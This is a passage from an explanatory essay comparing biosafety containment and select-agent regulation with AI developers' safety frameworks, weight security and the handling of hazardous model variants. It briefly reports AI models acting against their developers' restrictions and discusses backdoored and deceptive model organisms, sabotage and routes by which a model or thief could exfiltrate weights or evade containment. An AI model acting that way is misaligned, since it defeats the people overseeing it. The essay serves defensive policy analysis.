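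This is evidence for both sides. Anthropic accepted a delay of at least six weeks without waiting for its rivals, even though Amodei says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. So unilateral delay is possible. But Anthropic chose when and how long to delay, whereas the old commitment would have required it to wait until the safeguards were ready.

Biosafety rules make no exception for competition, so a laboratory without a BSL-4 suite can't work with Ebola virus on an open bench even if a laboratory abroad is doing so. Anthropic's argument for version 3.0 fits the race to train frontier models better than it fits containment. If a helpful-only checkpoint leaks from Anthropic, it does harm however careful other developers are, unless they have already released something equally capable. Guarding a stored checkpoint is also much cheaper than pausing, so Anthropic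 would be unlikely to lose its place at the frontier by doing so. A developer could therefore fully accept the argument for version 3.0 and still make unconditional promises about its hazardous variants.

### The thresholds in version 3.4

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and is the latest version. It has four thresholds:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
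|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | Keep the ASL-3 protections or improve on them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security near SL4 |
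| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Describe the models' capabilities, tendencies and monitoring in Risk Reports | A strong argument that the AI will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research and development | Security research, full logs of critical development work, alignment assessments and better testing of safeguards | Security near SL4, and protection even against malicious staff with full access |

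SL4 is the second-highest level on a scale of model security from the research institute RAND. It means roughly that a developer can withstand most operations by the most capable states.

The names CB-1 and CB-2 come from Anthropic's system cards. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. This is close to the old ASL-3 trigger, which also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

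CB-2 covers weapons that do not yet exist. Anthropic thinks the barrier to making them is scarce expertise, and a model reaches CB-2 if it can replace that expertise. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs that, without AI, would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A CB-2 model would let the team design, test, produce and spread an agent without that specialist. The harm would have to be at least comparable to that of COVID-19.

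Anthropic compares each model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. This is sensible because, if it used its competitors' latest models instead, every new model would seem to add little, and the industry could reach CB-2 without any developer having crossed the threshold.

At CB-2, Anthropic's own commitments fall well short of its advice to the industry. It recommends security near SL4 for all developers, but commits itself only to protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses. If Anthropic decided that a model had crossed CB-2, the policy would therefore not require it to strengthen security for the weights. The biosafety equivalent would be moving a pathogen from Risk Group 3 to Risk Group 4 without requiring stricter containment.

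### CB-1 and CB-2 in the system cards

Anthropic now releases its most capable model in two forms. Claude Fable, for general use, has safeguards that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos has more permissive safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations have direct access to it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both are the same underlying model. The hazard rating therefore applies to the weights, while the precautions depend on the user, much as one pathogen can need different biosafety levels for different work.

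Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, concludes that the model has reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company reached this conclusion "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

It came to the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November. Part of the evidence was an exercise in which teams of experts used the model on difficult scientific problems. One scenario involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another involved rare earths. According to passages thezvi quotes from the card, 13 of 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of 16 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without it, compared with 8.4 days for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5.

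These figures suggest that the model saves experts a lot of time, although the first two are the participants' own impressions. CB-2 requires more than that. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often cited barely relevant literature or overestimated how new its ideas were. A team that relied on it instead of a specialist would probably pursue bad plans. This is the best evidence that the model is below CB-2.

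The blogger agrees with the verdict but fairly complains that nobody knows what score would have changed it. The risk groups also leave room for judgement, but an outsider can look up a pathogen's lethality and infectious dose and dispute its classification. An outsider who reads that a model scored 3 out of 10 can't tell whether Anthropic would have acted at 5 or at 9.

### Whether the tier comes before the work

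A laboratory assesses a pathogen before starting an experiment, but a developer normally learns what a model can do only after training it, when the weights already exist and someone could steal them.

Anthropic first tried to solve this with a safety margin. Under version 1.0, its tests were meant to give warning while a model would still need six times as much training to reach the danger point. A year later, Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Version 2.0 also raised the maximum interval between rounds of testing from three months to six.

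The threshold for automated research works differently, because a forecast can be enough to meet it. One way to meet it is for AI to double the rate of progress in AI capabilities. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms each bring a threefold improvement a year, or ninefold together. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). The company need only "observe or expect" this doubling, provided that automation is a plausible cause of much of it and that further acceleration seems likely.

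On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author, quotes the filing as basing this determination on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the system card covers a single model, while the filing concerns the company's direction. Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

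The problem is easier for most hazardous variants. Researchers who build a model organism know beforehand which bad behaviour they want, and a team that makes a helpful-only version knows it will not refuse. Both can at least assign a provisional tier before training starts, as a biologist does with a modified virus. Only early checkpoints are likely to surprise a developer.

### The upper levels that never arrived

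Biologists have had definitions of all four biosafety levels since 1984, so a laboratory that wants to work at BSL-4 can look up the building requirements and decide whether it can afford to meet them.

Anthropic never had a comparable description of ASL-4. In October 2024, a year after introducing the levels, it was still "working on defining" the thresholds that would require ASL-4. Version 3.4 explains that the company gave up on the approach because it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model is dangerous or which measures will make it safe. The industry recommendations therefore ask for a strong argument that risk is low, in whatever form the developer chooses. Anthropic admits that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument.

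The change is defensible because the biosafety manual describes precautions that laboratories had already used on known organisms, while ASL-4 had to fit models that nobody had built. But a fixed list, unlike an argument, lets a company start building the expensive safeguards early and lets everyone else see whether it has.

Other developers do not use biosafety vocabulary. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in 2025, has two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels separately for each kind of risk, such as help with weapons or with AI research, and matches them with recommended levels of security. Neither company assigns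 a whole model a single level, such as 2 or 3. This is probably wise, since a model can be much better at hacking than at biology.

### Who enforces the levels

Anthropic calls the policy a "voluntary framework". The BMBL is also advisory, but select-agent inspectors and funders enforce much of its content, whereas no inspector can suspend Anthropic's permission to train a model.

Most of the checks are internal. The current Responsible Scaling Officer is Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Since version 3.2, in April 2026, the Trust has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers. Staff can report suspected violations through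 internal channels.

In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible, but nobody outside the company could check.

Outside review has since become more serious. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent about 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for automated research. Zinner reports that the public version of Anthropic's August report put the acceleration below a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from the private version.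 Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

This kind of scrutiny is useful, and it found something the public report had understated. But METR worked by invitation, and Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's review. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. It had no power to penalise the company, whereas a select-agent inspector can refer a laboratory to the FBI.

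Securities law may now put the strongest legal pressure on what Anthropic says about its thresholds. The company announced in a share prospectus that it had met the research threshold, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, but this only obliges Anthropic to describe its risks accurately, not to reduce them.

Anthropic would prefer outside enforcement. Its policy says that third parties should decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough. As Mathur describes it, the legislation Amodei proposed in November 2026 would require developers to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, and would let regulators block either step. This would be closer to select-agent registration than anything in Anthropic's own policy.

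### Internal and modified versions

The policy covers models used inside the company. Its threshold for misaligned AI mainly concerns systems that AI companies use heavily in their own work, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors. At the threshold for automated research, Anthropic recommends that developers account for staff tools with fewer restrictions than the public product, and for "unauthorized modification" of their models. It adds that even the chief executive should be unable to bypass the rules on internal use.

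These last points are recommendations for the whole industry, so Anthropic has not promised to follow them on its own. They also apply only at the highest threshold, even though a helpful-only version of a CB-1 model is already an internal tool with fewer restrictions than the product.

The word "unauthorized" leaves a larger gap. It covers a thief or a rogue employee who fine-tunes a model for harm, but researchers who remove a model's refusals for a test, or train it to deceive, usually have permission. None of the four thresholds gives the variants these researchers make a tier of their own.

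Some of the missing detail is in the Risk Reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on unreleased models and on the review that precedes internal deployment. It also cites Anthropic's experience with "adversarially-designed training processes" as evidence that its main models are unlikely to hide severe misalignment. Such training probably produces models that count as hazardous variants, but the report uses them as evidence about the main models' safety.

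A rating of the released model can also understate the capabilities of the models the company holds. thezvi notes that METR received an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 for testing, and that this version was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. A system card's conclusions about the released model would not be enough to decide how to store the stronger version.

The present thresholds would cover at most two of the four variants from the earlier worked example. A helpful-only version of a frontier model would count as CB-1 if the frontier model does, and would need ASL-3 protection against theft. The biology model would count only if fine-tuning had made it good enough to help an amateur. The small backdoored and misaligned models would meet none of the thresholds, since they can't help anyone build a weapon and no company relies on them for important work. That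 is reasonable for theft protection, but it means no rule governs which code repository researchers may connect the backdoored model to.

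## Containment barriers for organisms and for model weights

A laboratory's biosafety level determines which cabinets staff use, what they wear and what kind of room they work in. Model weights need different barriers because they are files, and the main worry is that somebody will copy them.

### How the biosafety levels build on each other

Each biosafety level combines four elements. Standard practices are the habits that every microbiologist learns, such as washing hands and not eating at the bench. Special practices are extra rules for a particular level, such as limits on who may enter. Primary barriers are the equipment closest to the organism and the worker, including cabinets, gloves and suits. Facility design, or the secondary barrier, includes the doors, walls and ventilation that protect people outside the room.

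These elements address the ways laboratory workers get infected. The fifth edition of the biosafety manual, which CDC and NIH published in 2009, lists five: needles and other sharp objects, splashes, swallowing (from sucking liquid into a pipette by mouth), animal bites and scratches, and inhaling an aerosol (a mist of tiny particles). The first four are easy to notice but account for less than 20% of reported infections. Most reports don't contain enough detail to identify the route, but investigators generally agree that aerosols probably caused many of the infections. Pipetting, blending and spinning samples all create aerosols, usually without anyone noticing. This is probably why so many of the requirements at the higher levels involve air.

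*Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), from the professional biosafety association ABSA International, describes what each biosafety level adds in the manual's current edition. The table combines that description with details from the trade magazine Lab Manager.

| Level | Suitable for | Practices | Primary barriers | Facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
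| BSL-1 | Well-understood agents that do not consistently make healthy adults ill | Hand-washing, no eating or drinking, care with sharp objects, decontamination of surfaces and waste | Gloves, coat and eye protection as needed | Ordinary room with a sink |
| BSL-2 | Agents that cause human disease and pose a moderate risk | Limited access, occupational health programme | Cabinet for any step that could splash or create an aerosol | Self-closing doors, steam steriliser available |
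| BSL-3 | Agents that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled | Controlled access, two containers around any live material that leaves | Cabinet for all work with infectious material, solid-front gown, respirator if needed | Two self-closing doors in a row, air that flows inward and does not recirculate |
| BSL-4 | Often fatal airborne agents without a vaccine or treatment, and related agents of unknown risk | Change of clothes on entry, shower on exit, daily inspection of containment, decontamination of everything that leaves | Full-body suit with its own air supply, or a sealed cabinet | Airlock, sealed inner shell, dedicated ventilation |

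At BSL-1, staff rely almost entirely on good habits. They work on an open bench, and the laboratory may not be separate from the building's general traffic, according to Boston University's *Biosafety Levels*. They wear gloves to keep the organism off their skin and use mechanical pipettes instead of pipetting by mouth.

BSL-2 adds the biosafety cabinet, a partly enclosed workbench whose fan draws air away from the worker and through a filter so that the worker doesn't inhale aerosols. BSL-2 also limits access to the lab to keep out people who do not know what is on the bench.

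At BSL-3, the room is also a barrier. Fans keep its air pressure lower than the corridor's, so air flows in rather than out when somebody opens a door. The entrance has two doors in a row, so one can stay closed while the other is open. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspection Checklist for BSL-3 Laboratories* describes the second door as an addition to the BSL-2 requirements, so a laboratory can't make up for careless needle handling with better ventilation.

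BSL-4 labs are designed on the assumption that any single barrier may fail. CDC's *Inspection Checklist for BSL-4 Suit Laboratories* requires a suit with higher pressure inside than outside, so that air leaks outward through a tear. On the way out, the worker passes through a chemical shower, an inner changing room, an ordinary shower and an outer changing room. Exhaust air goes through two fine-particle filters in series. Breathing air comes from redundant compressors with failure alarms, and the lab must have enough emergency air for everyone to get out. It must also have a backup way to disinfect suits if the chemical shower fails, such as a tank that drains by gravity.

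The alternative is a cabinet laboratory, where workers do not need suits. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspection Checklist for BSL-4 Cabinet Laboratories*, staff handle all infectious material inside a Class III cabinet, a sealed box with gloves built into its wall. Like a suit, the cabinet isolates the worker from the organism completely, but it does so by enclosing the organism rather than the worker.

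Laboratories must also show that the barriers still work. According to ABSA International, the current manual clarifies that BSL-3 facilities need annual performance tests. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspection Checklist for Biosafety* requires BSL-4 laboratories to verify and document their ventilation after major changes, such as replacing a fan.

In practice, the packages vary more than the table suggests. Lab Manager describes laboratories that call themselves "BSL-2+", a label that the manual does not define. It usually means BSL-3 practices in a BSL-2 room, but the meaning may vary between institutions. AI developers who promise protections "at least as strong as" a named level are likely to cause the same confusion.

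The fifth edition of the manual warns that staff may circumvent safeguards that are stricter than the risk requires. Model researchers could easily do the same. If a small deceptive model had to be stored as securely as a frontier model, someone would eventually copy it to a laptop to finish an experiment. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, reports that some weights at AI companies are still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expects companies to move them into data centres.

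### RAND's five security levels

The best-known scale for protecting model weights comes from a 2024 report for RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It defines each security level by the attacker a developer should be able to withstand:

| Security level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic or moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
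| SL4 | Most standard operations by the most capable institutions, such as leading state intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most operations that those institutions treat as a top priority |

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarizes a report that the security company's chief executive co-wrote. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack model weights and estimates how feasible each would be for each kind of attacker. It then recommends preliminary benchmarks for each security level.

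Both scales have numbered tiers, but a biosafety level is a list of practices and equipment that an inspector can check, such as a second door, while a RAND level is a prediction that a certain kind of attacker would fail. RAND's benchmarks help, but a developer could meet every benchmark and still lose its weights to an attack nobody had thought of.

RAND's approach makes sense against an opponent who adapts. A virus does not plan ways around containment, so a BSL-3 room that was good enough last year is probably good enough this year if its ventilation still works. Human attackers improve, and Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI models themselves to make less well-resourced attackers increasingly capable. A developer could therefore drop from SL3 to SL2 with its security unchanged, because criminals had acquired better tools.

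The disadvantage is that an outsider can't easily verify the level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out requirements for AI data centres that are meant to address this at the highest level. It describes an SL5 attacker as having state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. This first revision calls for requirements that can be updated and that slow developers down no more than necessary. If it succeeds, SL5 will be more like BSL-4, with a list of requirements that developers can build to and inspectors can check.

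### Which level developers have reached

*Security* notes that developers' current security levels are not public and can only estimate them. In 2025, Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended RAND levels from SL2 to SL4 for different capabilities, but the recommendation does not show that the company had reached them.

Anthropic claims to meet its own ASL-3 standard, not a RAND level. Like SL3, ASL-3 aims to stop non-state attackers, but SL3 also covers insiders, while ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders. Judging by the two definitions, ASL-3 seems to fall somewhere between SL2 and SL3, though Anthropic's actual security could be better or worse.

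SL5 appears to be out of reach for now. Nevo proposed a national sprint to achieve it, which suggests that no company had already done so.

Even a published level may not cover a company's hazardous variants. It would normally describe the systems that hold the company's most valuable models, and a small model organism may be on an ordinary research cluster.

Outside testing would help secure model weights. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and sketches several for AI. The strictest would include independent penetration tests by the government, in which testers try to break in. This is the nearest equivalent to the annual testing of a BSL-3 laboratory. The two milder schemes, one for companies that sell to the government and one run by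 the industry itself, would rely on vulnerability scans and third-party audits.

For the higher levels, a developer probably needs penetration tests as well as audits, since the levels are claims about what attackers can do. An audit can confirm that a company has a rule about who may copy a checkpoint, and a penetration test can show whether an intruder could copy it anyway.

### Limits on outbound data

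When Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls. For example, two people had to approve access to the weights, and staff computers could run only approved software. The company had also begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights.

The weights of a frontier model are far larger than the answers it gives, so a limit on the rate of outbound data can let useful answers through while making the weights slow to steal. A monitoring system can also detect and block unusually heavy traffic.

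A file of *S* bytes takes 8*S*/*R* seconds to transfer over a connection that carries *R* bits per second, because a byte has eight bits. The table applies this formula to a one-terabyte frontier model, OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120b at about 60 gigabytes, and a 100-megabyte adapter. An adapter is a small file of changes that a user loads with a base model, often a public one.

| File | Size | At 1 megabit per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
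|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | 1 terabyte | 93 days | 2.2 hours |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60 gigabytes | 5.6 days | 8 minutes |
| Adapter | 100 megabytes | 13 minutes | 0.8 seconds |

The 93 days help only if someone notices the theft before they end. If the security team takes a week to notice, a thief copying at 1 megabit per second will have about 76 gigabytes. That is less than 8% of the frontier model, and an incomplete set of weights is of little use. But it is more than all of gpt-oss-120b, and the thief will have copied the adapter within the first hour.

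A thief could also shrink the file first. Storing each number in a quarter of the space would cut the transfer from 93 days to about 23, but would make the model somewhat worse. Sending data through several connections would shorten the transfer further, unless the limit applies to all of them together.

**A bandwidth limit that protects a frontier model therefore does not protect a small hazardous modification.** To make the adapter take 93 days to transfer as well, the developer would have to reduce the limit to 100 bits per second, or about two words of plain text. Researchers could hardly run an experiment over a connection that slow.

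The bandwidth limit works best for a helpful-only version of a frontier model, because its weights file is as large as the commercial product's but only a few testers use it. At 1 megabit per second, the connection could carry about 40 answers of 500 words every second, far more than a test team can read. A public service with many millions of users would need much more capacity. A developer can therefore limit its hazardous variants much more strictly than the product, as long as it keeps them on separate systems.

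The theft of an adapter matters more when the adapter is hard to reproduce. Stealing the one for the small backdoored model in the earlier worked example would be pointless, because it would be easy to recreate. Theft of the biology model's adapter would be serious, because its developer may have used scarce data and expert labour to make a public model more dangerous, and anyone with the public model could use the stolen file to get the results of that work.

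An adapter for an unreleased base model is less useful to a thief, who would need the base model too. Building a hazardous variant on an unreleased model may therefore carry less risk from adapter theft than building it on a public one, although researchers often choose small public models because they seem safer.

A thief may need even less than the adapter. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the 2024 framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI systems, which exist in code, documents and people's heads. It identifies 44 ways to attack them and proposes five cumulative levels of protection. A short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some insights. A researcher who remembers which data made the biology model dangerous could leave with the important part, and a network limit would not detect it.

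For small variants, the developer needs barriers that do not depend on file size. It could keep the file on machines with no outbound connection, disable removable drives, and release results only after someone has checked them.

### Research environments that keep the file inside

Medical researchers already use trusted research environments, where approved users send their code to the data and never receive the records themselves. Only outputs that pass a risk check can leave. Bloomfield and colleagues, whose Biosecurity Data Levels sort pathogen data into tiers, want to use such environments for the most dangerous data. They cite OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States as evidence that the approach works at scale.

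The proposed environment would run on isolated machines with no inbound internet access. Staff would control which software packages users could install, and some existing environments also keep a public log of every job. Users would not be allowed to export the weights of any model they trained there on highly hazardous content. This rule covers a 100-megabyte adapter as well as a terabyte of weights, so it would apply to small files that a limit on outbound data could miss.

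The same arrangement would suit model organisms. A university team could send its test to the company that holds a deceptive checkpoint, run it there, and get the scores back, so there would be no second copy of the weights to protect. The team could also examine the model's internal workings, as long as its code ran where the weights are stored.

Checking the outputs would be harder than in medicine. A health researcher typically wants a table of averages, and a checker can see whether it might identify a patient. A list of a language model's test scores is just as easy to approve, but thousands of its answers about pathogens could be dangerous to read and could teach another model to give similar ones. The checker would at least catch the crudest attempts to steal weights, because a 100-megabyte adapter written out as text would be about as long as 200 novels and hard to disguise as a table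 of results.

Bloomfield and colleagues concede that the existing examples do not involve large AI training runs, which might need special computing clusters or partnerships with the biggest cloud companies. This is less of a problem for work on model variants, which rarely involves training from scratch.

Their proposal also includes alarms. One would detect suspicious behaviour, such as a large download a week before an employee leaves. Another would rely on decoy files that no legitimate project needs, so opening one suggests an intruder. For hazardous variants, a fake checkpoint with an attractive name would be easy to make. The people who run real experiments would have to know to leave it alone, or they would set off the alarm themselves.

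### Accidents, theft and models that act

Biosafety levels were written to prevent accidents. Biosafety cabinets, showers and inward airflow protect people who follow the rules, or at least mean no harm, but do little to stop a worker from stealing a vial. The biosafety manual deals with theft in a separate section on biosecurity, which ABSA International says now covers staff vetting, material control and cybersecurity.

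RAND's security levels for model weights rate protection against attackers, so they correspond to biosecurity rather than biosafety. AI has no comparable scale for accidents. A developer could reach SL5, the highest level, and still load the wrong checkpoint onto a public service by mistake.

Many of the missing rules would be routine and easy to follow. Staff could put a warning in the file name of every hazardous variant, store it apart from release candidates, and configure the deployment system to reject it. Before staff connect a backdoored model to a code repository, a second person could confirm that nobody else uses the repository. These precautions are equivalent to hand-washing and door signs at BSL-1, and they would probably prevent more accidents than another layer of encryption.

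BSL-4 also suggests that containment should hold when equipment breaks. If the system that limits outbound data fails, the connection should close rather than run at full speed. If monitoring stops, access to the variant should stop too. Software engineers know this principle well, but a developer under pressure may prefer a system that keeps working when a safeguard fails.

Biosafety levels do not address the danger of a model that acts on its own. Bacteria and viruses can grow or mutate, but they do not look for ways around a filter. Some AI models have acted against their developers' restrictions, including in 2026, so this danger is not purely theoretical.

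Infected animals move, bite and scratch, so biologists wrote separate biosafety levels for animal laboratories. When farm animals are loose in a room, laboratories build the containment around the facility's perimeter, according to Lab Manager. A model that can operate a computer similarly needs a barrier around everything it can reach, not only around the weights. The comparison is partial because a model, unlike a farm animal, may be able to read its containment plans or persuade someone to let it out.

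Some defences against thieves also work against a model. An outbound limit applies to any sender, so a model that tried to copy out its own terabyte of weights would need the same 93 days. But a model might do harm without moving its weights. It could write flawed code that a colleague then runs, and the code would pass through the outbound limit in a fraction of a second.

The barriers around model weights are also at risk, because most of them are software and AI companies use models to write software. Unlike a pathogen, a model could end up maintaining the system that is supposed to contain it. For models that might act against their developer, physical separation is therefore preferable to a software setting, and people or separate systems should control any software that remains.

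### Manheim's objection

David Manheim's *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* (2024) argues that the differences between the two fields are much more compelling than the similarities. He makes three comparisons. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little and have evolved defences, whereas AI could do harm through computers, infrastructure, the economy and politics. Societies have decades of experience and huge health budgets for fighting disease, but the ways to limit harm from AI are mostly theoretical. Biologists have standards that largely work when followed, while AI had no standards for developing risky new systems when he wrote.

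The first comparison is the strongest, although readers challenged parts of it. One pointed out that pathogens can also attack crops and ecosystems, and another doubted that any immunologist would call the immune system well understood. Manheim replied that immunologists at least have reliable, if expensive, methods for finding answers, whereas nobody can verify that an AI system is safe without deploying it.

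Containment depends more on the number of escape routes than on the number of possible victims. The biosafety manual can list five main routes of laboratory infection and match a barrier to each. RAND's team found 38 kinds of attack on weights, a longer list but one a security team can still work through. Nobody can write a complete list for a capable model that acts by itself, because it might find a route its developers had not considered. Manheim's objection is therefore strong against relying on biosafety to contain such a system, though weak against using it as a template for preventing staff accidents.

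His second comparison supports strict containment, if anything. Containing a dangerous model is more important if society has few ways to limit the damage after it gets out. Biologists follow the same reasoning when they reserve BSL-4 largely for agents without a vaccine or treatment.

AI's lack of standards is a poor reason to reject the analogy, because people who propose biosafety as a template are trying to supply them. Manheim notes that biologists follow precautions partly for their own safety. People who handle model variants don't have that incentive, so software or managers will need to enforce the rules.

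A reader replying to the same post on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that cybersecurity and biosecurity were much closer to each other than AI and biology. Manheim agreed that many of the differences disappear if one compares AI with cybersecurity instead, and that leaking model weights is partly a cybersecurity problem. The comparison with cybersecurity seems right for theft. RAND's levels draw more on computer security than on biology, and a developer that wants to stop a criminal gang should hire people who have done that before rather than a biosafety officer.

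The most useful reply came from a commenter called Steve, who objected to weighing similarities against differences at all. He argued that whether a comparison works depends on the point someone wants to make with it. For example, he and Manheim are very similar when the subject is the heart and circulation, but probably quite different when it is films. Manheim answered that people do use the AI comparison carelessly in practice, and that he strongly opposes general claims such as that AI should be regulated like pathogens.

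Both can be right. Manheim has in mind claims like "model weights need a BSL-4", which don't say what the barrier should stop. An engineer can test a more specific claim, such as "an outbound limit needs a backup, because BSL-4 laboratories put a second filter behind the first".

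## Select-agent registration, personnel vetting and restricted experiments

In the United States, the federal government decides who may have access to the most dangerous pathogens. A laboratory must register before it acquires a listed agent, and the FBI must check everyone who will be able to reach it. A few kinds of experiment also need individual approval.

### The lists and Tier 1

The Code of Federal Regulations has two lists of agents that threaten people. The first has 36 entries, such as Ebola virus, and only CDC regulates them. The second has eight "overlap" agents, such as anthrax bacteria and Nipah virus, which also threaten animals. CDC regulates these together with APHIS, the inspection service of the Department of Agriculture. APHIS also has its own list of agents that threaten plants, according to the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal.

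To decide whether to list an agent, the agencies consider how well it spreads, how stable it is in the air and whether treatments exist. Another Federal Register notice also includes how easily someone could produce the agent or alter its genes.

Thirteen of the 44 entries belong to Tier 1, the agents that pose the greatest risk if misused. The program originally treated all listed agents as equally risky. The tier dates from the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012), a final rule that followed a 2010 presidential order. In 2024, 52% of the 230 registered entities were registered for Tier 1 agents, according to the Federal Select Agent Program.

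### From application to certificate

A laboratory that wants to hold a listed agent goes through these steps:

1. It applies to CDC or APHIS, naming the agents and the work it plans to do with them.
2. It appoints a Responsible Official, an employee with the authority to enforce the rules on site.
3. The FBI checks the laboratory, the Responsible Official and anyone who owns or controls the laboratory. Government bodies and public universities are exempt from the checks on the institution and its owners.
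4. The laboratory writes plans for security, biosafety and incident response. It must review each plan every year and test it in a drill or exercise.
5. Federal inspectors visit and work through their checklists.
6. CDC or APHIS issues a certificate, which lasts at most three years.

The registration certificate covers one physical location, the agents named on it and specific activities, and the laboratory needs approval before it changes any of these. The laboratory must follow the rules for every agent on the certificate, even if it has none of them in stock.

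The Responsible Official must be physically present, not just available by telephone, and must have every registered room inspected each year. Staff must also receive the number of a federal hotline for reporting concerns anonymously. If the official leaves, the laboratory may keep working with its agents only if it appoints a government-vetted replacement. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a similar job, but the company chooses that person without outside approval and would break no law by leaving the post empty.

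### Who may have access

Under the regulations, a person has access to an agent if they possess it or can gain possession of it. A technician with a key to the freezer where an agent is stored therefore needs approval, even if they never open it. Cleaners and repair staff without approval need an escort to enter areas where they could reach an agent.

The government must deny access to select agents to anyone in categories set by a criminal statute, such as fugitives and people with felony convictions. It may also deny access to anyone a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. Approval lasts at most three years.

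In 2024, the program had 8,902 active assessments and denied access to 18 people. If about a third of the assessments came up for renewal that year, the denial rate was around 0.6%. The assessment may also deter people who expect to fail it, though nobody knows how many.

A background check mostly covers a person's past, so for Tier 1 agents the laboratory must also judge each person's suitability before granting access and keep monitoring it afterwards. Staff must report any incident or condition that could make them or a colleague unsafe to work with the agents. They also attend a yearly briefing on insider threats. Anyone with unescorted access to smallpox virus needs a Top Secret clearance.

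These rules address sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard leaves out. Applied to a helpful-only checkpoint, the definition of access would include an infrastructure engineer who could copy the file but has never run the model. It is less clear whether it would include a tester who can only send the model questions. The regulations count the ability to "use" an agent as possession, so a rule for AI would have to specify whether asking questions counts as use. For theft protection, it probably shouldn't, since the tester can't take the weights.

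Tier 1 laboratories also need at least three barriers and an intruder alarm. Security staff or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, or the barriers must delay an intruder until they arrive. Similarly, a limit on outbound data must delay anyone copying a model until staff can respond.

### Inspections and penalties

Federal inspectors may visit any registered site without warning and copy any relevant record. They inspect before the first registration, before each renewal and at least once in between. They also inspect when a laboratory wants to make a major change and after a serious incident. The program carried out 196 inspections in 2024, a little under one per registered entity. According to APHIS, final inspection reports took 16 days on average, and inspectors issued ten observations requiring immediate action.

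Unannounced inspections seem worth the trouble. Anderson-Samways and Acharya describe a study of about 2,250 violations that found more high-risk ones in unannounced inspections than in announced ones. Two of the former officials they interviewed said laboratories tidy up before a scheduled visit.

If the program suspends or revokes a registration, the laboratory must immediately stop using the agents, secure them and follow instructions on what to do with them. A revocation stays in force while the laboratory appeals. The health department's inspector general can also impose fines. These powers are rarely needed. In 2024 the program suspended or revoked no registrations, though it shared 14 security matters with the FBI and referred one entity to APHIS's enforcement staff.

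### Restricted experiments

Registration allows a laboratory to work with an agent, but not to do everything it likes with it. Three kinds of experiment need separate approval from the health secretary:

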